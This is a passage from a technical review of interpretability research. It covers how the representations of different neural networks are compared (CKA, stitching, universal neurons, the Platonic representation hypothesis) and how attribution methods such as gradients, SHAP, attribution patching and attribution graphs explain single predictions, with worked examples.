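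It doesn't fit easily with Bricken's results, because that dictionary did much better than the units in blind scoring and was trained on hidden units, not on the stream. Those results also conflict with Cammarata's 90%. The newer model or the better tools could account for the gap, but the two studies differ in both, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Blind scoring of units, random directions and dictionary features in the same dense model, on several kinds of text, would separate the effect of the model from that of the tools. Everything needed for that experiment has been available since 2023.

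## Comparing the representations of different networks

If single units are a network's natural parts, a second network trained for the same task should have many of the same units. The circuits programme's universality claim predicts this. Researchers had tested the prediction five years before "Zoom In", after first deciding what would count as the same unit.

Retraining the two-pixel network could reorder or mix its hidden units without changing what it computes. A measure that allows for mixing will detect similarities that unit-by-unit matching misses, but it may also give a perfect score to two layers that a researcher would want to tell apart. Much of the disagreement since 2015 is about whether a measure should allow for mixing.

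### Matching units

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, each from different random starting weights. Each network correctly classified between 58% and 59% of the ImageNet validation images. Li and colleagues recorded every unit's activation on those images, then paired each unit with the most strongly correlated unit in the same layer of another network.

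In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3. The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Mutual information, a more general measure of dependence, gave similar results.

When Li and colleagues required every unit to have its own partner, some units were paired with almost unrelated ones. One network might use six units for human faces where another uses five, which would leave the sixth without a counterpart. They therefore also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, using the same kind of penalty as in sparse coding to keep the sum short. The sums used an average of 4.7 of the 96 units in the first layer and 2.5 of the 256 in the second.

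Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn the same subspaces, or small groups of directions, but not the same individual units within them. Their evidence comes mainly from the first two layers. In deeper layers, where units matched worst, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and they did not know why. The networks might have learned different things there, or the same things in a more mixed form.

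They also suggested using the method on units that respond to two unrelated things, such as wheels and faces. The combination is probably useful if such a unit recurs in every network, and may be an accident of training if it doesn't. The same test would suit InceptionV1's cat-and-car unit.

### Comparing inputs instead of units

Neuroscientists can't match up the individual cells of two brains, let alone those of a monkey and a person. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues avoided this problem in 2008 with representational similarity analysis. A researcher presents the same inputs to both systems, makes a table for each system showing how similar its responses are for every pair of inputs, and compares the two tables. In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had already proposed comparing artificial networks using the distances between each network's activations for different inputs.

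Suppose a layer of two units outputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) for four inputs. Rotating the layer's outputs by 45 degrees changes these to (1.41, 0), (0, −1.41), (0, 1.41) and (−1.41, 0). Each old unit correlates with each new one at 0.71 or −0.71, so unit matching finds no close counterpart for any of them. But the four points still form a square with sides of 2 and diagonals of 2.83, so the table of distances between them is the same before and after the rotation.

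Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can match two layers whose representations differ by more than a rotation. It finds a weighted combination of each layer's units so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. In 2017 Maithra Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA, which first discards the directions along which a layer's activations vary least, since these may be mostly noise. Projection-weighted CCA, a 2018 refinement by Ari Morcos and colleagues, gives more weight to the combinations that account for more of a layer's activity.

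Basic canonical correlation gives the same score after any reversible linear change to a layer's activations. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved that any measure with this property gives two layers the same score against any third layer, whatever the two represent, if each has at least as many units as there are inputs in the comparison and its activations for those inputs are linearly independent. This can happen even when the comparison uses the whole training set, because some layers have more units than the training set has examples.

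Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. In its most common form, linear CKA, the formula is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y are tables of activations for the two layers, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator compares every unit in one layer with every unit in the other. You can also compute it by multiplying the two layers' tables of similarities between inputs entry by entry and summing the products, so linear CKA is a form of representational similarity analysis.

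In the four-input example, XᵀX has 4s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √32 ≈ 5.66. YᵀY is the same. All four entries of YᵀX are 2.83 or −2.83, and their squares sum to 32. The similarity is therefore 32 / (5.66 × 5.66) = 1, even though no unit in one network correlates above 0.71 with any unit in the other.

Multiplying the second unit's output by 10, instead of rotating the layer, leaves canonical correlation at 1 but lowers CKA to 0.71. Kornblith and colleagues considered CKA's sensitivity to scale an advantage because networks trained from different starting points tend to have similar directions of largest variation, and because the size of activations affects how training proceeds.

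"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (Kornblith et al., 2019) tested similarity measures on ten image networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, at most 15.1% for SVCCA and 11.1% for projection-weighted CCA. In transformers, every measure did reasonably well, so CKA's advantage was specific to the image networks.

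With CKA they also found that wider networks were more similar to one another, and that early layers, but not later ones, were similar in networks trained on different image datasets. These findings countered earlier reports that the middle layers of retrained networks had little in common. In one of those reports, Wang and colleagues (2018) looked for sets of units in two networks that could reconstruct each other, and found only very small sets.

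The two results are compatible, because CKA mostly reflects the directions along which activations vary most. Kornblith and colleagues found that, in one late layer with 64 units, two networks shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes they were trained to recognise. Two layers can therefore have a high CKA score and still differ along most of their directions.

### Model stitching

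Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi took a more practical approach in 2015. To stitch two trained networks f and g together, one takes the first k layers of f and the remaining layers of g, and trains a simple linear layer h to connect them:

input → f₁ … fₖ → h → gₖ₊₁ … gₘ → output.

If the combined network performs well, g can use f's representation after a linear conversion. For two copies of the two-pixel network with their units in opposite orders, h only has to swap the units.

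*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lenc and Vedaldi could stitch a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on scenes and keep good performance, and that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues extended this to networks trained without labels, which aligned closely with networks trained on labels. Moschella and colleagues later joined networks without training a connecting layer. They described each input by its similarities to other inputs, which let them combine the first part of an English model with the last part of a French one.

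Stitching tests whether a network can use a representation, which a similarity score can't show. But it doesn't show that the two networks organise information in the same way, because h can discard anything that g doesn't need.

### Changing the score without changing the network

By 2022 researchers were using linear CKA to compare architectures, study forgetting and explain how extra width affects a network. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) showed that the score may have little to do with what a network does.

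They began with a proof about moving some of the points in a representation while leaving the rest in place. In the four-input example, moving the fourth point further and further away lowers the CKA between the original and altered versions towards 0.47. With 10,000 inputs spread evenly over the same four positions, moving just one of them far enough would lower it to about 0.0001.

Davari and colleagues confirmed this with activations from a trained image network. Moving a single point lowered CKA, although the point had to move a long way. They also moved the activations for a whole class of pictures in a direction that kept them separate from the other classes. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to nearly zero, but one linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90% accuracy.

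Researchers often plot the CKA between every pair of layers as a grid and draw conclusions from the pattern. Davari and colleagues then altered the network itself, retraining it to keep its outputs while producing grids that looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. CKA can also be misleadingly high. The early layers of a normally trained network scored as fairly similar to those of an untrained network and of one that had memorised random labels, although their filters looked very different.

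Davari and colleagues wrote that they did not mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, and that some of these changes may rarely occur in practice. But the weakness also matters in networks that nobody has manipulated, because other researchers had already traced a striking pattern in the CKA grids of large networks to a few dominant inputs. Davari's group recommended using several measures and saying what kind of similarity each one captures.

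Later researchers mostly addressed other weaknesses or added to the criticism. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a correction for CKA scores that are too high because there are few inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, reports a comparison in which another measure, orthogonal Procrustes, generally followed changes in a network's behaviour more closely than CKA did. Procrustes finds the rotation that best lines up two sets of activations and measures the remaining distance.

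*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can approach zero between two networks that compute the same function if they contain different numbers of copies of the same units. In the four-input example, suppose one network has ten copies of the first unit and one of the second, and the other network has the reverse. The next layer can easily compensate by adjusting its weights, but CKA is only 0.20.

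### Universal neurons

The word "universality" was used for this question before the Circuits articles. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) used SVCCA and CKA to compare recurrent networks trained on the same tasks, and found that their representations clustered by architecture. "Zoom In" made a claim about individual features, which these measures can't test directly because two layers can have a CKA of 1 even if none of their units match.

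Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, went back to unit matching and cited Li's group as a source for the method. They used five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point, and recorded every unit's activation on 100 million tokens. For each unit in one model, they found the best-correlated unit in each of the other four. They then repeated the search after randomly rotating the other models' layers, and calculated

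excess correlation = average over models of (best match among units − best match after rotation).

The subtraction matters because, with thousands of candidates, even a random direction will correlate somewhat with any unit. A high excess means another model has a similar unit, not just the same information spread across a layer.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that no principle determines the threshold. It is also stricter than Li's, which required only a correlation of 0.5 with one other network, with nothing subtracted. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether language models have fewer recurring units than image networks.

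The units that recurred were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to one word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters had a unit that responded to the letter and to words beginning with it. Others responded to a comma in the previous position, to negation, or to medical text. One lowered the probability of years between 1700 and 2050. Many of the recurring units had near-duplicates in the same model, so the duplication that can distort CKA may be a problem in practice.

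*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows universal neurons through training. They appeared early, more than 80% remained universal at later stages, and removing them significantly raised the model's loss. Huh and colleagues also describe the "Rosetta Neurons" that Dravid and colleagues found in 2023, which respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models.

This partly supports the claim in "Zoom In", but most of the evidence is closer to Li's original conclusion that some units recur across networks and many don't. The evidence is also mostly consistent with the negative results that Gurnee and colleagues quote, including a 2023 finding by Brown and colleagues that networks "do not converge to a unique basis". Gurnee's group took its own result as further evidence that single units are the wrong thing to study for most purposes. That goes too far, because two networks could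 each have readable units without having the same ones.

### Dictionaries from different training runs

Two networks might share a feature as a direction in activation space even if no individual unit recurs, so sparse dictionaries could reveal similarities that unit matching misses. But sparse autoencoders also start from random weights, so two of them might learn different dictionaries from the same activations. We need to know whether those dictionaries agree before using them to compare networks.

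*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that larger dictionaries had a smaller share of directions with a match in a second dictionary trained from a different starting point. The share was 91.8% with 512 directions, 87.0% with 4,096, and 54.5% with 32,768. The largest dictionary also used more directions for each activation, so size may not be the only cause.

Almost half of the largest dictionary's directions therefore depended on chance. If two networks' dictionaries disagreed to the same extent, that would be weak evidence that the networks themselves differ. A direction missing from one dictionary may still be important to that network, since the autoencoder may have split it up or left it out.

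The methods for these comparisons closely resemble the ones from 2015. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pairs features one to one, much as Li and colleagues paired units, but credits its procedure to a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) presents a way to estimate how often each feature reappears across many training runs. Its title is very close to Li and colleagues' conclusion about units, but refers to features from dictionaries, which were meant to improve on units.

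Researchers can also look for one set of features that several models share. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the usual assumption that pictures, text and other data all come from one underlying source that training recovers. Dictionary methods also assume that the recovered representation is sparse. A method that looks for shared features from the start needs a control to show that those features came from training.

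*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) includes such controls, although it studies the main dimensions of a representation, which are not necessarily dictionary features. It scores each dimension by how well it recurs across 162 trained vision models. The average score was 0.196 for dimensions from trained models, 0.031 for dimensions taken directly from the pixels, and 0.030 for random noise. So the dimensions that vision models share don't simply come from the strongest patterns in the images.

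### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim than "Zoom In". They proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when one is trained only on pictures and another only on text. They named the hypothesis after Plato's cave, in which people see only the shadows of real things. They gave several possible reasons for the convergence, including that fewer representations can work for many tasks than for one, and that larger models are more likely to reach the best representation.

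Huh and colleagues cite older work in support of their case, including stitching and CKA, but their own experiments mainly used a different measure. For each input, they found its k nearest neighbours in each model and calculated the fraction that the two models shared. If two of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the input scores 0.2. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists SVCCA, CKA and stitching studies alongside the Platonic hypothesis as evidence for universal representations.

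"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. It also compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar.

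*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that this link between performance and similarity is limited to the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, did find a trend with CKA, but attributed most of it to model size. In wide layers tested on few inputs, chance correlations add up, so CKA is above zero even for unrelated data. Researchers also usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Larger models could therefore seem to converge even if they did not.

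To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pictures and captions so that they no longer matched, recalculated the best score each time, and used a high value among the results as the new zero. If the raw score is 0.40 and the new zero is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. With this correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place near each other, but not in the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

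Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the neighbour measure in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Huh and colleagues had used only 1,024 captioned pictures, so an input's ten nearest neighbours might not be very similar to it. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger collection, the vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while the language model matches it with captions about the same make. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection, which suggests that the models share broad categories but not finer structure. The increase in overlap with better language models also levelled off among recent ones.

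In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree largely because some use stricter tests than others. Two models that agree on every distance must agree on every neighbour, but the reverse isn't true. They also found that Gröger's correction can remove a real trend, because the chance level of a best-of-all-layers score depends on how many dimensions a model's activations effectively use. For the first LLaMA models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and size into −0.85. When they compared the models at a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction. They therefore consider it an open question whether whole representations converge.

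They attribute the fall in neighbour overlap at least partly to using a fixed number of neighbours, k, because the k nearest neighbours lie closer as a collection grows. Koepke and colleagues had made much the same point. In their control, however, pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept a stable overlap as the collection grew, even with k fixed. Some pairs of models can therefore pass the stricter test, but the vision and language models did not.

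## Linear explanations of a single input

Similarity scores compare two networks over a collection of inputs, so they can't explain why either network gave a particular answer. A ReLU network's answer to a single input is unusually simple to explain, because once we know which units are on, the rest of the computation is only multiplication and addition.

### The exact map

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, one output and no biases. The input weights are (1, −1) for the first hidden unit and (1, 1) for the second, and the output weights are (1, 2), so

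y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂).

For the input (2, 1), the hidden totals are 1 and 3. Both units are on, so the network acts as the linear map (x₁ − x₂) + 2(x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂, and the output is 7. For the input (1, 2), the totals are −1 and 3. The first unit is off, so the map becomes 2(x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the output is 6. The first map would have given 5 for this input.

In matrix form this is

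y = V D(x) W x,

where W holds the input weights, V holds the output weights, and D(x) is a mask with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Only the mask depends on the input. A deeper network has a mask after every hidden layer, but the product of all the matrices is still a single matrix. *Contrastive Embeddings for Neural Architectures* (2021) points out that convolutional and pooling layers fit the same scheme. Biases add a constant to each map.

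The map stays the same until some unit switches on or off. In the example, with positive inputs, that happens where x₁ = x₂. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes how these switching points divide the space of inputs into flat-sided regions, each with its own map. Within a region, the map is exact for large changes as well as small ones. A first-order Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's value from its slope at one point, is usually an approximation, but *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) notes that it is exact near an input to this kind of network. In trained networks, the number of regions typically grows as the number of ReLUs raised to the power of the number of inputs, so a network that takes photographs as input has too many regions to list.

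Researchers have used these maps since at least 2016, when Wang and colleagues stacked the maps for many inputs into one table to analyse trained networks. Nagamine and Mesgarani (2017), in *Understanding the Representation and Computation of Multilayer Perceptrons*, constructed the exact map for each input to a speech recogniser. In 2019 Mohan and colleagues used the maps of networks that remove noise from images. In 2022 Sid Black and colleagues proposed the regions as a unit of study for mechanistic interpretability.

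### Five ways to score an input

Most researchers who wanted to explain single decisions used methods that also apply to networks without an exact map. In the formulas below, f is the network's output and sᵢ is the score for input i.

The simplest score is the gradient,

sᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ.

David Baehrens and colleagues explained individual predictions with the gradient of a classifier's probability in 2010, and Karen Simonyan and colleagues plotted the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel in 2013. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, and it correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. At the input (2, 1), the gradient is (3, 1), the same as the exact map. Multiplying each entry by its input gives (6, 1), which adds up to the output of 7, so gradient times input divides the output among the inputs.

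A gradient can miss an input that matters, a problem called saturation. Suppose a network computes the smaller of x and 1, and x is 2. The gradient is 0 because a small change in x has no effect, but lowering x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in proportion to what they contributed:

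Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is its weight into unit j, and R is the share each unit receives. Without biases, the shares in every layer add up to the output under the basic rule. At (2, 1), the hidden units receive 1 and 6. The first unit passes 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, and the second passes them 4 and 2, so the totals are (6, 1) again. For a ReLU network without biases, this rule agrees with gradient times input. Other versions treat positive and negative contributions differently.

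Integrated gradients, from Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b to the input:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt.

The scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half the line and 0 for the other half. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the change of 2 gives the correct score of 1. In the two-unit network, the line from (1, 2) to (2, 1) has the map (2, 2) for half its length and (3, 1) for the rest. The average is (2.5, 1.5), so the scores are 2.5 and −1.5. They add up to 1, which is the change in output from 6 to 7.

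LIME, from Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, needs only the network's outputs. It runs variants z of the input through the network and fits a simple model g, often a short weighted sum, by minimising

Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

The weight π(z) is larger for variants closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. LIME guarantees only the best fit to the chosen variants with the chosen weights. If each variant of the input (2, 1) keeps or zeroes each value, the output is 7 with both values, 6 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 0 with neither. With equal weights and no penalty, the fitted scores are 5.5 and 1.5, plus a constant of 0.25, so the fitted model predicts 7.25 for the original input, whose actual output is 7.

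Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's SHAP (2017) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players. It adds the inputs one at a time and averages each input's effect over every possible order:

sᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. In the example, x₁ adds 6 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so it scores 5.5, and x₂ scores 1.5. SHAP's scores are complete, and they are the only complete scores of this additive form that give absent inputs zero and never lower an input's score when its effect increases in every combination. Computing exact scores requires running the model on every subset of inputs, so in practice researchers estimate them.

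Even for a network with two inputs, different methods can therefore divide the output of 7 as (6, 1) or (5.5, 1.5). Both answers are valid because the methods measure the effects of different changes to the input. A saliency map alone doesn't show which change its author had in mind.

### Tests with random weights and labels

Nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a photograph looks like, so *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) used a weaker test of whether a map depends on the network it is supposed to explain. The researchers compared maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained one that had the same design and random weights. They also compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. If a method gives much the same map for both networks in a comparison, the map can't be showing what the network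 learned.

The maps from some popular methods barely changed. The clearest failures were Guided Backprop, which discards negative signals as it works back through the ReLUs, and its variants. Their maps also looked the most like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a network. A map of a bird can look convincing just because it traces the bird's outline.

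Plain gradients did better. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version of the test that randomises one layer after another, starting from the output. The gradient map changed a great deal, and so did SmoothGrad's map, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. Gradient times input kept the outline of the bird throughout, probably because multiplying by the pixel values redraws the picture whatever the gradients are. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods Adebayo's group tested fully passed, and numerical measures sometimes distinguished maps that looked almost the same.

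*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results of such checks depend on the pictures used. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a good map and a bad one may both highlight it. The researchers therefore made pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Each network's maps highlighted the object it was trained to name and differed from those of a random network. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed, so this test does not favor either method.

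This reply weakens the case for using the original tests to rank methods, but the warning about edge detectors still holds. Passing either test is only a minimum requirement, because a method that finds the right object may still be wrong about which parts of it affected the answer. Bricken's group later applied the same kind of control to sparse dictionaries by shuffling a language model's weights.

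### Impossibility results

Even a saliency method that depends on the network may not answer the user's question. Someone who was refused a loan might want to know whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that a score from a complete and linear method may give no information about this. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

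The theorem is that one can choose almost any behaviour near an input and any score for a feature, and then construct a model that has both. For example, suppose there is only one feature, x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. One model outputs x. Another model's output rises from 0 to 4 at x = 1 and then falls to 2 at x = 2. Completeness requires both scores to be 2, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. But raising x slightly from 2 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's. Someone who sees only the scores can do no better than guess which model they have.

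*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* acknowledges that any summary will be the same for some pair of different models. How much the result matters in practice depends on whether trained networks behave like the constructed ones, which a worst-case theorem can't show. The theorem also doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they aren't complete, and gradients do show how small changes in the input affect the output. The most direct way to find the effect of a larger change in income is to change the income and run the model again.

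*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two features carry nearly the same information, no ranking without ties can be both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models. One model may rely on the first feature and another on the second, so a faithful ranking must change its order from one model to the other. Allowing ties avoids the contradiction. The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer. The result is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from one model which features matter in general, but not for someone explaining that one model.

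### Attribution patching

Researchers who study a network's internal components also choose between measuring effects and estimating them. Activation patching measures a component's effect directly by replacing its activation on one prompt with its activation on another, but it needs a new run for every component and prompt. In 2023 Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates every component's effect from one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients.

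If M is a score such as the model's preference for one answer over another, and a component's activation changes from a to a′, then

exact effect = M(a′) − M(a), estimate = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a.

This is a gradient method applied to activations instead of pixels. Suppose the two inputs of the small network are activations inside a larger one. They are (1, 2) on the first prompt and (2, 1) on the second. Replacing the first pair with the second changes the output from 6 to 7, so the exact effect is 1. The gradient on the first prompt is (2, 2) and the activations change by (1, −1), so the estimated effect is 0. In the opposite direction, the exact effect is −1 and the estimate is −2. Both estimates are wrong because a unit switches on or off between the two pairs.

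*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed et al., 2023) used the method to score the connections between components and compared the estimates with the exact effects. The two were fairly weakly correlated, with a linear fit explaining about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The estimates were also about twice as large as the exact effects. In the case the paper examined closely, moving an activation gradually towards its replacement had a strong effect at first and a weaker one later, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the total effect.

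The quality of the estimates also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that control robots from pictures and written instructions. For one of them, π₀.₅, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.089, not significantly different from zero. Attribution patching predicted that changing the directions in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative.

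Saturation causes some of these errors. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a token's weight is 0.01, a small change in its underlying score has almost no effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) credits János Kramár and colleagues with pointing out this problem in 2024. It calculates that the weight becomes large only after the score has risen by about log(1/0.01), or 4.6. The weight is then about 0.5, but extrapolating from the original slope gives about 0.06. Attribution patching can therefore miss a component whose main effect is to redirect attention.

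Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. If H is the table of second derivatives of M, which describes how the slope changes, and δ is the change in activation, then

error = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms.

Earlier fixes had used only the curvature of the component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the full network's curvature was between 2 and 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Including the full network's curvature, in five steps along the path from a to a′, reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

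This correction assumes that M changes smoothly. In the small ReLU network, the curvature is zero on both sides of the switching point, so a single correction would leave the estimate at 0. Taking several steps helps in both cases because the later steps use the slopes on the far side. Integrated gradients already worked this way in 2017, and Zhang and Wang used it as one of their main comparisons. In their hardest test, the multi-step correction was more accurate than integrated gradients and used less than a third of the computation.

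Zhang, Zheng and Wang took a more empirical approach in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026). They noticed that many components' errors on the same prompt have the same sign, and that a component tends to have similar errors on different prompts for the same task. They therefore measured a few effects exactly and used the errors in those estimates to adjust the others. On single prompts in Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same amount of computing time to check the largest estimates. For average effects over many prompts that tested factual knowledge, it reduced the error of uncorrected estimates by 75% to 79%.

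Zhang and colleagues also mention relevance patching, a 2025 method that replaces gradients with propagation rules like those of 2015. Researchers on internal components have extended the older saliency methods and faced the same faults. Their great advantage is that they can check an estimate by carrying out the patch. To check a saliency map in the same way, researchers would first have to decide what it means to remove part of a photograph.

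### Attribution graphs

A list of important components doesn't show how they affect one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, drew these effects as a graph for one prompt at a time. They first replaced the model's layers of ordinary units with a transcoder, a second network with sparse features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to produce a layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer's computation. In their version, a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

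For each prompt, they added whatever the transcoder had missed as fixed error terms, so that the outputs matched the original model exactly. They then froze two operations at their values for that prompt, the attention patterns and the denominators that normalise the size of activations. With these fixed, each feature's total before its activation function is a weighted sum of earlier quantities:

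hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s and wₛₜ is its combined weight, over all linear paths, into feature t. The sum also includes the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Each product aₛwₛₜ is an edge in the graph. This is gradient times input again, and the edges add up to the total for the same reason that 6 and 1 add up to 7.

The model completed one prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". The graph had paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from those to features that promote "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of a group of features in the model and checking which later features changed. The results mostly agreed with the graph.

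They did the same for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some paths tracked the approximate size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last column. However, reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, whereas the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

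An attribution graph shows intermediate steps that a saliency map leaves out, and researchers can test each one by experiment. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open-weight models, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapted it to models that also process images. The method would work with a model's own units in place of the transcoder, and researchers who later traced circuits at the neuron level prefer those units.

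Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information passes between tokens but not why the model moved it. The word "National" had little influence in the "DAG" graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns. Their experiments also kept those patterns fixed, so a graph that agrees with an experiment may still be incomplete.

How much freezing attention weights matters depends on the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that freezing them preserved 90% of the effect of replacing a model's whole state at one point. But interventions learned by optimisation also had side effects, which came largely through attention.

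The graph is also valid only near its own prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges further away. Even on that prompt, they note, matching outputs don't guarantee that the transcoder and the original model use the same mechanism. Without the error terms and frozen attention, their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude the easiest predictions. They also simplified the graphs to make them readable. Their usual settings cut the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

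Researchers tried to go beyond single prompts by looking at the direct weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. Many of the largest weights joined features with no clear relation. Features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which has no effect in practice. Emphasizing connections between features that are often active together made the connections easier to interpret, but the result then depended heavily on the text used to measure how often features were active together.

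### Exact and averaged maps for language models

The exact map at the start of this section requires ReLUs and no biases. Many recent language models have no biases in their linear layers, but they use smoother activation functions, as well as attention and normalisation. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) shows how to write the whole calculation as one linear map per input token. Each nonlinear operation in these models has the form A(x)·x, so one can fix A at its value for a particular prompt and treat the remaining x as the variable.

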